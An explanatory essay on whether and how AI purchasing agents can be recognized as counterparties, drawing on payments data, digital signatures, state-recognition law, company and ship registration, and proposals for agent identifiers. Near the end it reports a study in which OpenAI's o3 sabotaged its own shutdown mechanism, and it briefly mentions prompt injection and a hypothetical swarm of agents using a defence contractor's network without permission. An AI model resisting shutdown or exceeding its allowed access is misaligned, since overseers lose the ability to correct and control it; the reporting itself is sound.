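# Recognizing AI agents as counterparties in transactions

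## What it means to treat an AI agent as a counterparty

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as ordering goods or paying invoices, with little step-by-step human direction. In 2026, agents began placing a noticeable number of orders at ordinary online shops, and a few banks and card companies tested agents that deal with other agents. Sellers have always had to ask whether customers are who they claim to be and whether the card is theirs. When the customer is an agent, the seller must also decide whether to treat it as an identifiable party whose actions someone is responsible for.

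In commerce, a counterparty is the other side of a deal. "Recognition" means deciding to treat an agent as having a certain status, which can range from modest (the seller knows whose agent this is) to very large (the agent is itself a party to the contract). Because people use "recognition" for the whole range, an argument for the modest status can easily seem to establish the large one.

### The parts order and the four roles

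Suppose a workshop that builds machines runs low on a component. Its AI purchasing agent exchanges messages with a supplier's AI sales agent about price and delivery, then orders 48 parts at €100 each, €4,800 in all. No human reads the exchange. The workshop's owner learns of the order when the parts or the invoice arrives.

The workshop is the purchasing agent's principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. The operator is whoever runs the agent. That could be the workshop itself, but a small business is more likely to subscribe to a purchasing service, and then the operator is a software firm with many such customers. The model developer is the company that trained the underlying AI model, and it has probably never heard of the workshop. The counterparty is the supplier. On the supplier's side the same roles appear in mirror image:

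| Role | Buying side | Selling side |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The workshop | The supplier |
| Operator | A software firm that runs the purchasing agent | The supplier's own IT department |
| Model developer | The AI company whose model the purchasing agent uses | Possibly the same AI company |
| Counterparty | The supplier | The workshop |

Most people today would fill in the last row to show that the supplier sold parts to the workshop, which used the purchasing agent to buy them. Treating the agent as a counterparty in the full sense would mean writing its name in that row instead.

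One company can be both developer and operator. OpenAI trains the models behind ChatGPT and also runs ChatGPT, so when ChatGPT buys a kettle for someone, OpenAI holds both roles and the shopper is the principal. The roles still need separate names, because a mistake can start with any of them. If the workshop wanted fewer than 48 parts, the supplier cannot tell from the order whether the workshop entered a wrong stock figure, the operator wrote bad instructions, or the model misread good ones.

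### How much agents buy

Published figures on AI and shopping measure different things, and the largest usually do not count purchases by agents. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), which draws on the fraud-prevention company's own network of merchants, distinguishes three measures. AI-referred traffic counts people who click through to a shop from an AI assistant, AI-influenced sales are those in which AI played any part, and agentic orders are those an agent placed. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that AI traffic to American retail sites rose 91% in a year, but this figure measures people following links, not purchases completed by agents.

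Agents themselves still place a very small share of orders. *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the payments company Adyen put agents' orders at less than 0.5% of what it processed from Black Friday to Cyber Monday. Accertify, a fraud-prevention firm, found that agents ordered from 55% of the retailers in its Black Friday sample but made well under 1% of the purchases. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) cites New York Times reporting that agents placed $20 million of orders through the payment processor Stripe over the long weekend. Stripe processed $40 billion over the same days of 2025, which would make the agents' share about 0.05%. Visa does not disclose how many of the 281 billion transactions it handled in its latest financial year began with an agent, but its chief executive called the agent business "very small"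 next to the rest, according to *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026).

On Forter's network, agents' orders over Cyber Week were 197 times the level of the 2025 peak season. This increase is consistent with a share below 1% because agents bought almost nothing a year earlier. More than half of the agent orders in the last week of November came from Muse, an assistant that Meta introduced only in September.

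Estimates differ on whether agents make large or small purchases. Forter puts the average agent order at $218, compared with $98 for a direct purchase. But Hobart-Williams also cites research, which Mastercard quoted in July, that gives agents 0.4% of global e-commerce transactions by number and 0.2% by value. That would make the average agent purchase half the size of the average purchase. The research predates Muse and covers the whole world, while Forter's figures cover its own merchants, including travel companies where agents spend $509 an order. They could both be right about what they measured, but neither is a safe basis for a general claim about the size of agent purchases.

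Shoppers' reluctance probably explains some of the gap between browsing and buying. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task and 23% trust it to handle transactions for them. In January, Accenture, a consultancy, surveyed 25,590 consumers in 16 countries and found that only 9% were open to fully autonomous shopping.

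Forecasts go far beyond this. Ndidi Oteh, who heads Accenture's marketing and commerce arm, told Lichtenberg's *Fortune* colleague on stage that she expects agents to make about 10% of purchases around the next Cyber Monday. *Know your agent* (Gordon, 2026) repeats a forecast by the consultancy McKinsey that agents could orchestrate up to $5 trillion of consumer spending by 2030. Other analysts expect a tiny fraction of that. These are guesses about a market whose main product is three months old, and some of the forecasters sell services to that market.

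The figures above cover agents that buy from shops, mostly for consumers. Deals with agents on both sides are even rarer. Birch (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*, expects business purchasing to grow, with procurement agents reordering stock and finance agents paying invoices. Visa has named automatic invoice payment as one of the first uses likely to gain commercial traction. For now there are live pilots, but Daly (2026), in *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud*, judges them to be far from agents that pick a vendor, negotiate terms and close the deal alone. The parts order is therefore somewhat ahead of common practice, though every component of it exists.

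### Keys, signatures, certificates and tokens

The supplier's sales agent has received a message ordering 48 parts in the workshop's name, but anyone could have typed it. The tools for checking who sent such a message come from cryptography and are mostly decades old.

The starting point is a key pair, two long numbers that a computer generates together. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. The scheme works because it would take impractically long to calculate the private key from the public one.

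A digital signature is a further number that the sender computes from a message and a private key. In outline there are two operations:

- Sign(private key, message) → signature
- Verify(public key, message, signature) → accept or reject

Verification succeeds only if the signature came from the matching private key and the message has not changed since it was signed. If someone changes 48 to 480 on the way, the check fails. A valid signature shows that someone holding the private key signed this text, though that could be a thief with a copy of the key. It does not show that the workshop wanted the parts, and it does not hide the order, which anyone can still read.

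A public key doesn't identify its owner, so the supplier also needs a way to know whose it is. A certificate is a statement, signed by an issuer the supplier already trusts, that ties a public key to a name, usually until a stated date. The supplier's trust in the workshop's key then depends on its trust in the issuer, including how carefully the issuer checked the name. A certificate is one kind of credential, a digitally signed statement about an agent that others can check. The same technique can produce a mandate, a signed record of what a principal allows an agent to do, up to what amount and until when.

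An access token works more like a hotel key card. A server issues it to software for certain actions and normally for a limited time, so the workshop's bank could let the purchasing agent pay invoices without giving it the owner's password. Many tokens work for whoever holds them, which makes them convenient but also worth stealing. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations give agents their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are long-lived passwords used by several programs. After an incident, the log of a shared key can show that a program used it, but not which one.

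Finally, a protocol is an agreed set of message formats and steps that lets two programs written by strangers complete an exchange. OpenAI and Google each have a commerce protocol through which a shop hands its checkout to the agent. Most agents do not use one. Forter found that in the week of 23 November, 80% of agent orders went through the shop's own web pages, with the agent filling in forms as a shopper would, up from 15% in early September. The shop then sees a browser session and, unless the agent signs its requests, has to work out for itself that software is controlling it.

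### Four questions inside "recognition"

With these tools the supplier can make some progress on the €4,800 order. How much depends on which of four questions it is asking:

1. Who is behind the agent?
2. What may the agent do?
3. Who answers if the deal fails?
4. Is the agent itself a party to the deal?

The payments industry has concentrated on the first items on this list. Zhuoqun Bian of Ant Digital Technologies, part of the Chinese payments group Ant, told a forum in September that financial firms will need to know who the agent is, whom it belongs to and who authorised it, as Gordon reports. Birch similarly argues that merchants cannot manage fraud or disputes unless they know which agent they are dealing with, whom it is acting for and whether that party told it to do this. That seems right, but a merchant who knows all three still does not know who bears the loss when something goes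 wrong, or what legal status the agent has.

Knowing who is behind an agent does not settle what the agent may do. The certificate may show beyond reasonable doubt that the key belongs to the workshop, but the workshop may have capped its agent at €2,000 an order. Sometimes the name itself is of little use. Birch gives the example of a chain of authority that starts with a shell company, where the agent's credential becomes "a well-signed statement about nobody" because the signature verifies but there is no one to collect from.

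Establishing that an agent had permission to act does not settle who is liable for its mistakes. Suppose the purchasing agent stays within its mandate but picks a similar catalogue number, and the parts arrive with the wrong thread. Whether the workshop has to pay anyway or can recover the money from the operator depends on contracts and local law, and a signature check cannot settle it. Such mistakes will not be rare. Visa (2026) ran 22 AI models through 15 shopping challenges, and they failed 42.8% of the attempts. The best model passed 82.2%. The test involved shoppers who had not yet worked out what they wanted, which is harder than reordering a known part, so the workshop's failure rate should be lower, but not zero. Better credentials will not remove the problem because, as Otsuka and colleagues point out, the same model can give different outputs for identical inputs, so verifying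 what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do.

Suppose a certificate names the workshop, a mandate covers orders of €4,800, and the workshop has promised in writing to pay for whatever its agent orders within that mandate. The supplier can answer yes to the first three questions on the list and ship the parts, and still answer no to the fourth without contradicting itself. The agent owns nothing and owes nothing, so if the invoice goes unpaid, the supplier will pursue the workshop. Similarly, the company that owns a vending machine takes the money and hears the complaints, and nobody thinks the machine has entered into a contract.

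Otsuka and colleagues describe AI agents as having no legal personhood, with an identity delegated from a human or organisational principal. Birch writes that agents have no money, rights or liabilities, and adds "(Yet.)".

If AI agents gained legal standing, the supplier's other problems would remain. A limited company is a legal party, but a seller may still not know who controls it, whether the person on the phone is authorized to sign for it, or whether it has any money. The same doubts would apply to an agent. The supplier could sue the agent, but might lose its claim on the workshop, which has a bank account that the agent may lack.

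Whether an agent is itself a party is also a different kind of question from the others. Evidence can show whose key signed an order and what a mandate allows, and a contract can set who pays. But the supplier cannot determine an agent's legal status by inspecting the agent more closely, because a legislature or a court has to decide what would qualify an agent as a party and what follows if it qualifies. Governments face a similar decision when a territory declares independence and cites the Montevideo criteria for statehood, which come from a 1933 treaty.

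## How states recognize one another, and how far the comparison holds

For two centuries governments have had to decide what to do when a breakaway territory claims to be a state. The lawyers who advised them learned to distinguish finding that a party already has a status from giving it that status, and dealing with a representative from accepting a new member of the community of states. These distinctions are also useful to the supplier in the parts order.

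Applying these distinctions to software is an analogy and has no legal force. In *From Slaves to Synths*, Chesterman (2026) examines whether AI systems should become legal persons, which hold rights and duties in their own name. Chesterman compares AI systems with companies, animals and rivers rather than with states.

### The Montevideo criteria

The usual starting point is the 1933 *Convention on Rights and Duties of States*, which lawyers usually call the Montevideo Convention. Under Article 1, a state should have a permanent population, a defined territory, a government, and the capacity to deal with other states. Only seventeen states have joined the treaty, all in the Americas, but lawyers elsewhere use its four criteria as the standard definition of a state.

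Under Article 3 of the Montevideo Convention, a state's political existence "is independent of recognition by the other states". A state may defend itself, make laws and set up courts before any other state recognizes it. Under Article 6, recognition means only that one state accepts another's legal personality, with the rights and duties that international law attaches to it.

### The declaratory and constitutive views

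Article 3 expresses the declaratory view that a state exists once it meets the factual criteria, and that recognition only acknowledges this. On the constitutive view, recognition by other states makes an entity a state.

Crawford (2019), in *Recognition of states and governments*, prefers the declaratory view, largely because the consequences of the alternative are hard to accept. If recognition creates states, someone has to decide how many recognitions are enough. An entity that half the world recognizes would exist only for that half. A government could also refuse to recognize a neighbour and then claim it was free to annex the neighbour's land. In practice, governments that refuse to recognize a state still make legal claims against it. Several Arab states refused to recognize Israel but held it to the law of war and human rights law, which is difficult to explain if they thought it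 was not a state. In the preface to *The Creation of States*, Crawford writes that he does not see how international law can coherently leave statehood to the discretion of each existing state.

The best argument for the constitutive view is that somebody has to decide whether a breakaway territory governs itself, and it is often hard to tell. Chile's revolution broke out in 1810, Spanish troops suppressed it in 1814, and the insurgents won their decisive victory only in 1817, so an observer in 1812 could easily have misjudged whether Chile governed itself. Lauterpacht (1944), in *Recognition of States in International Law*, argued that existing states must settle such questions because no impartial body has the authority to do so.

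In his account, existing states stand in for the missing tribunal, and they have a legal duty to recognize a community once it meets the criteria, so they are not free to decide as they please. Recognition declares an existing fact, but it also creates the full rights and duties of statehood between the two states concerned.

Lauterpacht's main evidence was a rule, accepted by nearly all international lawyers, that a state commits a wrong if it recognizes a breakaway territory while the parent state still has a real prospect of winning it back. This rule presupposes an objective test for when recognition becomes lawful. He found it hard to believe that the test protects the parent state but gives the new state no claim. He also said he knew of no government document that treated recognition as a matter of grace. The nearest was an 1822 line by George Canning, the British foreign secretary,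 which Lauterpacht read as a reply to Spain and not as a claim against the new Latin American republics.

Other lawyers objected to the duty. Kunz (1950), in *Critical Remarks on Lauterpacht's Recognition in International Law*, answered that the law contains neither a right to recognition nor a duty to grant it. Briggs (1949), in *Recognition of States*, treated the duty as a convenient assumption for defenders of the constitutive view, because without it a community could be a state for some governments and not for others. Crawford thinks that a constitutive view with such a duty attached is just the declaratory view in another form.

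That last criticism seems right. If the facts oblige everyone to recognize a state, then the facts, rather than recognition, make it a state. Lauterpacht's evidence is also weaker than it looks, because he relied on what governments professed and set their motives aside, and governments rarely say they are acting out of self-interest. But he was right that someone has to apply the criteria. Crawford keeps a narrower duty that is easier to defend. No state has to announce recognition or exchange ambassadors, but a state that ignores the basic rights of an entity with the marks of statehood takes a legal risk.

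### Somaliland, before and after recognition

Somaliland, in the north of Somalia, declared independence in 1991. It has its own government, currency and security forces, as The National's *Somalia warns Israel’s Somaliland recognition threatens Horn of Africa stability* (2025) describes. According to RUSI's *Selective Diplomacy*, it had no international recognition until Israel recognized it on 26 December 2025. Whether it was a state before then depends on whether statehood requires recognition.

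On the declaratory view, whether Somaliland is a state depends on conditions there, not on Israel's decision. If Somaliland met the four criteria, it had probably been a state for many years. *Two Distinct Legal Regimes of State Recognition* (Opinio Juris, 2026) reports Israel's assertion that Somaliland meets them, and concludes that the recognition appears to be neither premature nor an endorsement of an unlawful situation. But people who share the declaratory view can disagree about the facts. *Recognition of Somaliland* (University of Birmingham) notes that Crawford regarded Somaliland as an unsuccessful attempt at secession. If that is still correct, Somaliland was still not a state on 27 December.

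On the constitutive view, Somaliland was not a state on 25 December, however well it governed itself. Two days later it was a state in its relations with Israel but not with Somalia. According to a United Nations record of the meeting, Somalia's delegate told the Security Council that Somaliland is legally incapable of entering into any agreement. Lauterpacht called this kind of relative statehood a "grotesque spectacle".

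Recognition has practical effects whichever view is correct. Crawford wrote in 2019 that there is little value in asserting that Somaliland is a state if no one will engage with it as one. allAfrica's *Somalia* (2026) reports that Israel's ambassador has since presented his credentials to Somaliland's president in Hargeisa. Kilibarda, who defends a mixed theory, therefore asks whether recognition can make statehood "opposable" to an existing state, so that the new state can rely on its status against that state in particular. Similarly, a supplier needs to know what it can hold the workshop to, and it can usually leave the question of the agent's status in the abstract to others.

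### Governments, envoys and the Estrada doctrine

Recognizing a state differs from recognizing its government. The state is the legal entity, and the government normally acts on its behalf. If rebels overthrow the government, the state continues to exist and keeps its territory, and other states only have to decide whom to deal with. The usual standard for recognizing a government, which the arbitrator in the Tinoco case applied to Costa Rica, is secure control of all or most of the territory.

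For today's agents, this part of the doctrine is more useful than the part about new states. In the parts order, the workshop corresponds to the state, because it is the lasting legal entity that will owe the money. The purchasing agent corresponds to a representative, probably most closely an envoy. The preamble to the Montevideo Convention records that the delegates showed one another their "Full Powers", the documents that authorised them to sign for their governments, before they agreed on the text. This check established which government each delegate could commit, but it did not make the delegate a state. A mandate that lets the purchasing agent spend €4,800 of the workshop's money has the same function and limits.

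Governments that have doubts about a regime may also recognize it "de facto", as the authority in actual control, while withholding recognition "de jure", as the rightful government. Crawford distrusts general statements about the difference, because governments can use the terms to express reluctance, doubt that the regime will last, or an objection to how it took power. He also holds that the distinction applies only to governments and that there is no such thing as a de facto state. In practice, governments have applied it to states too. Lauterpacht describes how the United States and, to some extent, Britain long refused de jure recognition to Estonia, Latvia and Finland because Russia might reunite.

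A government can accept some consequences of control without accepting that the control is lawful. After Germany annexed Austria in 1938, some governments accepted the result for purposes such as nationality and consular relations, but did not accept that it was legal. Similarly, a supplier can answer an unfamiliar agent's questions about prices and stock but refuse its orders until the workshop confirms the agent's mandate.

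In September 1930, Mexico's foreign secretary, Genaro Estrada, announced that Mexico would no longer express any view on recognizing governments that came to power through a coup or revolution. It would only keep its diplomats in place or withdraw them. Jessup (1931), in *The Estrada Doctrine*, explains that Mexico considered recognition an affront to the sovereignty of foreign regimes because it assumed a right to judge their legal capacity. Britain adopted a similar practice in 1980, after finding that people mistook its recognition of a government for approval.

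Many shops already treat agents in a similar way. They sell to any browser session with a valid card, without deciding whether a person or an agent is filling in the form.

Jessup also identified a problem the policy doesn't solve. If rebels hold the capital while the old government holds the ports, foreign diplomats still have to choose whom to talk to, and anyone who owes the state money has to choose whom to pay. Britain faced this problem during the Libyan uprising. Despite its policy, it certified that it considered the National Transitional Council the legitimate government, which gave the council access to Libya's bank accounts in England. The supplier would face a similar choice if two agents wrote to it in the workshop's name, one ordering 48 parts and the other cancelling the order. Even without deciding what an agent is, it would have to decide which message to act on.

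Dealing with an entity does not by itself mean recognizing it. Article 7 of the Montevideo Convention allows tacit recognition only through an act that implies an intention to recognize. For states, Lauterpacht accepted only a bilateral treaty, the formal opening of diplomatic relations and, probably, a formal permit for a consul as such acts. Negotiations and unofficial contacts are not enough. By the same reasoning, a supplier that ships 48 parts on an agent's order has not conceded that the agent is a party to the sale.

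### Turning the criteria into tests for an agent

Three of the four Montevideo criteria have a reasonable counterpart:

| Criterion for a state | Test for an agent | In the parts order |
|---|---|---|
| Defined territory | A boundary around what counts as the agent | The model, instructions, stock data and keys that together produce the order |
| Government | Effective control by someone | The operator can change the instructions or stop the agent |
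| Capacity for relations with other states | Authority to commit | The workshop's mandate covers a €4,800 order |
| Permanent population | No good counterpart | None |

The boundary can be inexact, just as states with disputed borders are still states. The supplier mainly needs to know whether a particular message came from inside the boundary. If someone outside it copied the key and typed the order, the order is not the agent's.

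The test of control works differently for agents, because outside control weakens a state's claim to recognition but strengthens an agent's. If a foreign power directs a territory's government, lawyers speak of a puppet state and doubt that it is a state at all. A supplier, however, hopes that someone controls a purchasing agent, because whoever can direct and stop it is the obvious person to contact when an order goes wrong.

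States and agents also get their authority to commit from different sources. An independent state makes treaties in its own right, while the purchasing agent can commit only the workshop, and only because the workshop allowed it to. Chesterman describes a status of this kind, in which AI systems may act on behalf of humans "but never in their own name". An agent could therefore pass all three tests without coming closer to being a legal party.

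An agent has no equivalent of a state's population. Its running copies are not inhabitants, since the operator adds and removes them as demand changes, and the operator's customers use the agent but do not belong to it. This difference matters because statehood is important largely for the sake of the people who live in the territory. They need courts, passports and valid marriages whatever foreign governments think of their rulers. If a shop refuses to deal with an agent, no residents suffer, although the agent's principal may lose a sale.

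With these tests in place, the two views of recognition can apply to different questions. The declaratory view suits the questions of who sent the agent and what it may do, because the workshop either issued a mandate or didn't, and the supplier's check only discovers which. The constitutive view suits the question of whether the agent is itself a party, because, as Chesterman writes of companies, recognition as a person before the law "remains in the gift of the state". The question of who is responsible for a failed deal falls between the two views, because it depends on both facts and law.

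The strange results of relative statehood are also less troubling here, at least for modest forms of recognition. If one marketplace accepts an operator's credential and another rejects it, the agent has a status in one and not in the other, much as some shops take a card that others refuse. It would be more serious if one country made agents legal parties while its neighbour treated them as ordinary software. The supplier might then be owed €4,800 by an agent that its own courts do not recognize as a legal party.

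### Where the comparison with states fails

People own, copy and delete agents at will, which has no parallel among independent states. Under the Montevideo Convention, a state has the right to defend its integrity even before others recognize it (Article 3), and other states may not intervene in its affairs (Article 8). Applied literally to agents, these rules would entitle the purchasing agent to resist its operator's attempts to shut it down, a power the supplier wants the operator to have. Copying causes a different problem, because a second Somaliland with the same government and seal cannot appear overnight, but an operator can start a thousand copies of an agent in minutes and give each of them access to the same key.

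Recognition of a state is also meant to last. Article 6 makes it unconditional and irrevocable, though several governments have recognized Kosovo and later withdrawn their recognition. An agent's mandate, by contrast, is limited from the start, and the workshop needs to be able to cancel it immediately if someone steals the key.

The most important difference is that courts and legislatures can settle an agent's legal status. No institution has comparable power to settle Somaliland's status over Somalia's objection, and Lauterpacht gave existing states the job of recognizing new ones only because no impartial body could do it. With agents, a parliament can pass a law on who pays for an agent's orders, and a court can apply it to a supplier or a workshop that disagrees. This removes most of the case for letting each counterparty decide an agent's legal status for itself. The case is somewhat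 stronger across borders, where the workshop and the supplier may answer to different legislatures and neither can overrule the other.

Canning's 1825 argument to Spain, which Lauterpacht quotes at length, shows why these differences matter. Canning started from the principle that every political community must answer to others for its conduct. He argued that Spain could not reasonably answer for American provinces it no longer controlled, and that Britain could not treat their inhabitants as pirates and outlaws indefinitely. Britain therefore had to recognize the new republics so that there would be someone to hold responsible.

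The option that Canning ruled out is still available for the purchasing agent. The workshop chose to use the agent, the operator can restrict it or switch it off, and a court can order either of them to pay. His principle therefore supports finding the people behind the agent and gives no reason to make the agent a party. This conclusion might change if nobody could control the agents. Chesterman accepts that legislatures could in principle create a new kind of legal person if a system became so independent that no person or company could be held liable under ordinary rules.

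### Foreign companies and ships under a flag

Law has two other models for entities that do business far from home, and in some respects both fit agents better than the state model does.

The American model for foreign companies goes back to *Bank of Augusta v. Earle*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1839. A Georgia bank's agent had bought a bill of exchange, a tradable order to pay money, in Mobile, Alabama. When the bill went unpaid, the bank sued Joseph Earle, who had endorsed it, and Earle argued that a Georgia corporation could not make a contract in Alabama. Chief Justice Roger Taney agreed that a corporation exists only through the law of the state that created it and cannot migrate to another. But he held that it could still make contracts elsewhere through its agents if its charter allowed them and the host state had not shown that it objected. Courts call this courtesy between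 legal systems comity, and it left Alabama free to exclude foreign banks by law.

This model explains better than the state model how a legal status created in one country can be recognized in another. A company is created under legislation and entered in a register, so there is an authority above it from the start. If one country made certain agents legal parties, courts elsewhere would have to decide, as in Earle, whether to honour a status that another legal system had created. Chesterman thinks other states would probably do so. The charter is also a useful comparison, because it limits what a company may do much as a mandate limits an agent.

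As with states, lawyers have disagreed about whether the law creates a company as a legal person or recognizes one that already exists. The concession theory holds that a company exists because the state creates it, while the realist theory holds that it has some independent reality that the law ought to acknowledge.

But the company model depends on someone having already granted legal personality, and no one has granted it to the purchasing agent. Chesterman adds that companies are groups of humans, and that courts can trace a company's decisions to people. An AI system with legal personality could instead help its makers avoid responsibility.

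Ships are closer to what agents are now. A ship is property that crosses borders and can cause damage or give rise to debts far from its owner. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea of 1982, each state sets its own conditions for registering ships, and a ship has the nationality of the state whose flag it may fly. It may sail under only one flag at a time. The flag state must keep a register and effectively supervise the ships on it. A port official can therefore find out which state is responsible for supervising a ship without having to decide whether the ship is a legal person. In many countries, creditors can also have a court seize the ship until someone pays or provides security, which gives them something of value to claim against even when the owner is abroad.

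Ship registration is a better model than states or companies for supervision and for separating a registered thing from its responsible owner. However, an agent register could easily reproduce its weaknesses. Owners can choose a flag with lenient supervision, and although the convention requires a "genuine link" between ship and flag state, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held in 1999 that other states may not use the lack of such a link to challenge a registration. The model is also less useful for contracts, because a ship's master does the negotiating and traditionally had authority to bind the owner for necessary supplies in a distant port, whereas a purchasing agent is both the registered property and the one that places the order.

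For the €4,800 order, the ship model is the best guide to identifying the agent and the people responsible for it, and the law on envoys is the best guide to the agent's authority. The company model would matter more if a legislature made agents legal parties.

Ships are easier to register than AI agents because a hull is a single physical object, and its identification number stays with it when the name, owner or flag changes. The purchasing agent has no equivalent, since the developer can replace the model, the operator can rewrite the instructions, and ten copies can run at once. Anyone who wants to register agents must therefore first define what counts as one agent.

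## Deciding what counts as one agent, and as the same agent later

Counting agents is hardest when they work in groups. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) begins with a hypothetical case set in 2030. A householder taps "Yes" when the Claude app offers to speed up a slow internet connection. The Claude agent starts seventeen copies of itself, and some of them consult an analysis service built on GPT-7. A cluster of small, cheap Qwen agents probes the router and looks for nearby access points. Alexa, which runs the home's devices, coordinates with the others.

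Three months later, two FBI agents come to the door because the home has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The Qwens had consulted MeshBoost, a crowd-sourced mapping service, and something calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" had approved one of the connections. Nobody admits to running that Claude, and the Qwens shut down months ago. How many AI actors are there in this story?

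### Six things an identifier could name

The answer depends on what the identifier attaches to:

| The identifier names | Number in the broadband case | What it would tell the supplier in the parts order |
|---|---|---|
| A model | Three to five | Which AI model produced the order |
| A running instance | More than 20 | Which running copy sent it |
| A session | More than 20, with the 17 copies linked to one original | Which instructions and messages led to it |
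| A deployment by one operator | At least four | Who set up the agent and can switch it off |
| A group of cooperating agents | Anything from one to more than 20 | Which agents are working towards the same goal |
| A legal entity | No AI system, but one householder and several companies | Where to send the invoice |

A model's name lets the supplier look up known weaknesses, but it doesn't identify the buyer, because the workshop and a competitor may both buy through the same model. Otsuka and colleagues add that developers' published disclosures about their models don't prove that the model now running is the one described.

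An identifier for a running instance can show which process sent an order for parts, on which machine and under whose cloud account. But one purchasing agent may run as thousands of processes, and the process that placed the order may no longer exist when the parts arrive.

A session is one user and one history of interaction, roughly a single chat. This is the best unit for investigating a mistake, because the history contains the instructions that led to it. It fits less well when an agent carries memories from one session to the next, such as a purchasing agent that remembers last month's prices.

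A deployment is the agent as its operator has set it up, with its instructions, tools and keys. This is probably the most useful technical unit for the supplier, who can trace it to someone able to stop the agent. But an attacker can change the agent's behaviour without changing the deployment, by hiding text in a message that overrides the agent's instructions. And if the software firm runs one deployment for hundreds of customers, the deployment's identifier does not show which customer wants 48 parts.

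Grouping agents by their goals would show the supplier whether two apparently rival bidders are working together, but nobody can observe goals directly. Arbel and colleagues point out that two instances may behave alike while pursuing different goals, or differently while pursuing the same one.

A supplier that knows the name of a legal entity knows whom to bill, but if the workshop runs a hundred agents, the supplier cannot tell from that name which one to switch off.

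For the €4,800 order, the supplier needs to identify the deployment and the legal entity. The other units matter mainly when something has gone wrong. A single record can include several units. *AICID* (2026), a prototype identifier for AI systems that contribute to scientific papers, gives each contributor a permanent number and a public page listing the base model and its version, the human operator and the contributor's published work.

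### IDs for AI systems

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), the best-known earlier proposal, attaches the identifier to a session. Each ID contains a unique string that refers to the session and "attributes", which can be any information useful to someone dealing with the session. The attributes might include past incidents, safety test results, the agent's instructions, or links to other systems. They can concern one session, one user, or every version of a system. Chan and colleagues compare the ID to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies one particular plane and can be used to look up its maintenance history.

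The links would help with swarms because, if a session starts others, their IDs can point back to it. An investigator who found one of the seventeen Claude copies could then trace it to the householder's tap on the screen. This works only where someone issued an ID, so it would not have explained the mysterious Claude, which nobody claimed.

For the supplier to rely on an ID, four things have to be true:

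1. The ID it receives is the one that the author created.
2. The author is who it claims to be.
3. The ID belongs to the session that is presenting it.
4. The supplier trusts the author.

A signature satisfies the first two conditions but not the third, because an attacker can attach a genuine signed ID to a different agent. Chan and colleagues call this instance spoofing. They propose binding the ID to each output of the session, so that a copied ID does not match the attacker's messages.

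They recommend only limited experiments, chiefly where agents move money or contact people. For example, a payment service might handle fewer requests per minute from agents without IDs, but it should still serve them. They leave for later work cases where one company runs a system for a second company, which modifies it and offers it to customers. Many purchasing agents will be built this way, and it is unclear which company should write the ID and vouch for it.

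### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues think that schemes like this one solve only part of the problem. Thin identity, in their terms, links an agent's action to a responsible human or company. Thick identity distinguishes one agent from another as a lasting actor with its own goals. Thin identity links the parts order to the workshop. Thick identity would show whether today's agent is the one that ordered too many parts in March, and whether ten copies in the same warehouse are ten actors or one.

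Even thin identity is hard to establish. Starting a new copy of an agent is far easier than stealing someone's identity or setting up a shell company, and anyone who might be liable for an agent's acts has a reason to make those acts hard to trace.

Arbel and colleagues argue that even if the law could trace every act to a person, that would not be enough, because some of those people will be abroad, dead or unable to pay. Even a solvent and careful principal cannot foresee everything an agent will do, since its goals come from a mixture of training, instructions and circumstances that nobody fully controls, and checking every decision would cost more than the agent saves. They compare the agent to a Wal-Mart employee who goes on a murderous rampage. It may make sense to sue Wal-Mart if its managers encouraged the crime or could easily have prevented it, but the law also needs to punish the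 employee, who knew the plan and could have chosen not to carry it out.

They therefore want the law to act on agents directly, for example by fining them or taking away their permissions. This doesn't require agents to be conscious. They argue that an agent that works around slow hardware or a missing tool should also change course when a penalty would keep it from its goal.

However, a penalty has to fall on the right actor. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, and suppose that Anna gets the blame whenever either misbehaves. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If both twins are happy as long as either gets what she wants, punishing one is still useless, because Anna will confess to Betty's crimes and give Betty her assets so that no court can seize them. The law has to treat the twins as two actors in the first case and as one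 in the second. Likewise, it has to draw the boundaries between AI agents where their goals differ.

Some evidence suggests that these boundaries affect what models do. In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety group, found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers also told models that the computer held their only copy, those that already resisted shutdown did so more often. These models may therefore treat a copy's survival as a partial substitute for their own, though the effect was small.

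The opposing view is older and simpler. The legal scholar Jack Balkin, whom Arbel and colleagues quote, wrote in 2015 that the law does not treat AI agents as having rights or responsibilities, so the key question is how to divide rights and duties among human beings when AI systems cause benefits or injuries. If Balkin is right, the law needs only thin identity.

For buying and selling today, Balkin's view is the stronger one. The purchasing agent has no savings for a court to take, and its operator can rewrite its instructions at any time, whereas the Wal-Mart employee has savings, fears prison, and has a character that Wal-Mart cannot rewrite. The argument from the cost of supervision shows only that careful principals will sometimes have harmful agents. Making principals pay even when they had been careful would still compensate the supplier, and would discourage people from using agents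 they cannot predict.

The remaining difficult case is an agent with nobody behind it whom a court can make pay. Thick identity would help there only if the agent had its own assets, so Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation", a company run by AI systems, to hold them. They hope this will also solve the counting problem, since AI systems that control valuable property would have reason to share it only with others that have the same goals. Otherwise an outsider has to decide where one agent ends and another begins, and they concede that copying, merging and constant updates make this very difficult.

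### Fingerprinting an agent by what it does

Even if an agent's goals are hidden, it might still be recognizable by its behaviour. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) propose an identity with four layers: a record of the agent's algorithm, a record of its behaviour, a key pair, and a signed link to its owner.

The record of the algorithm includes a hash of the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and in practice it changes if anyone alters the file. Agents from the same release share a hash, so the hash cannot be used to tell them apart. An outsider also cannot recalculate the hash once the agent is running, because the operator keeps the weights secret.

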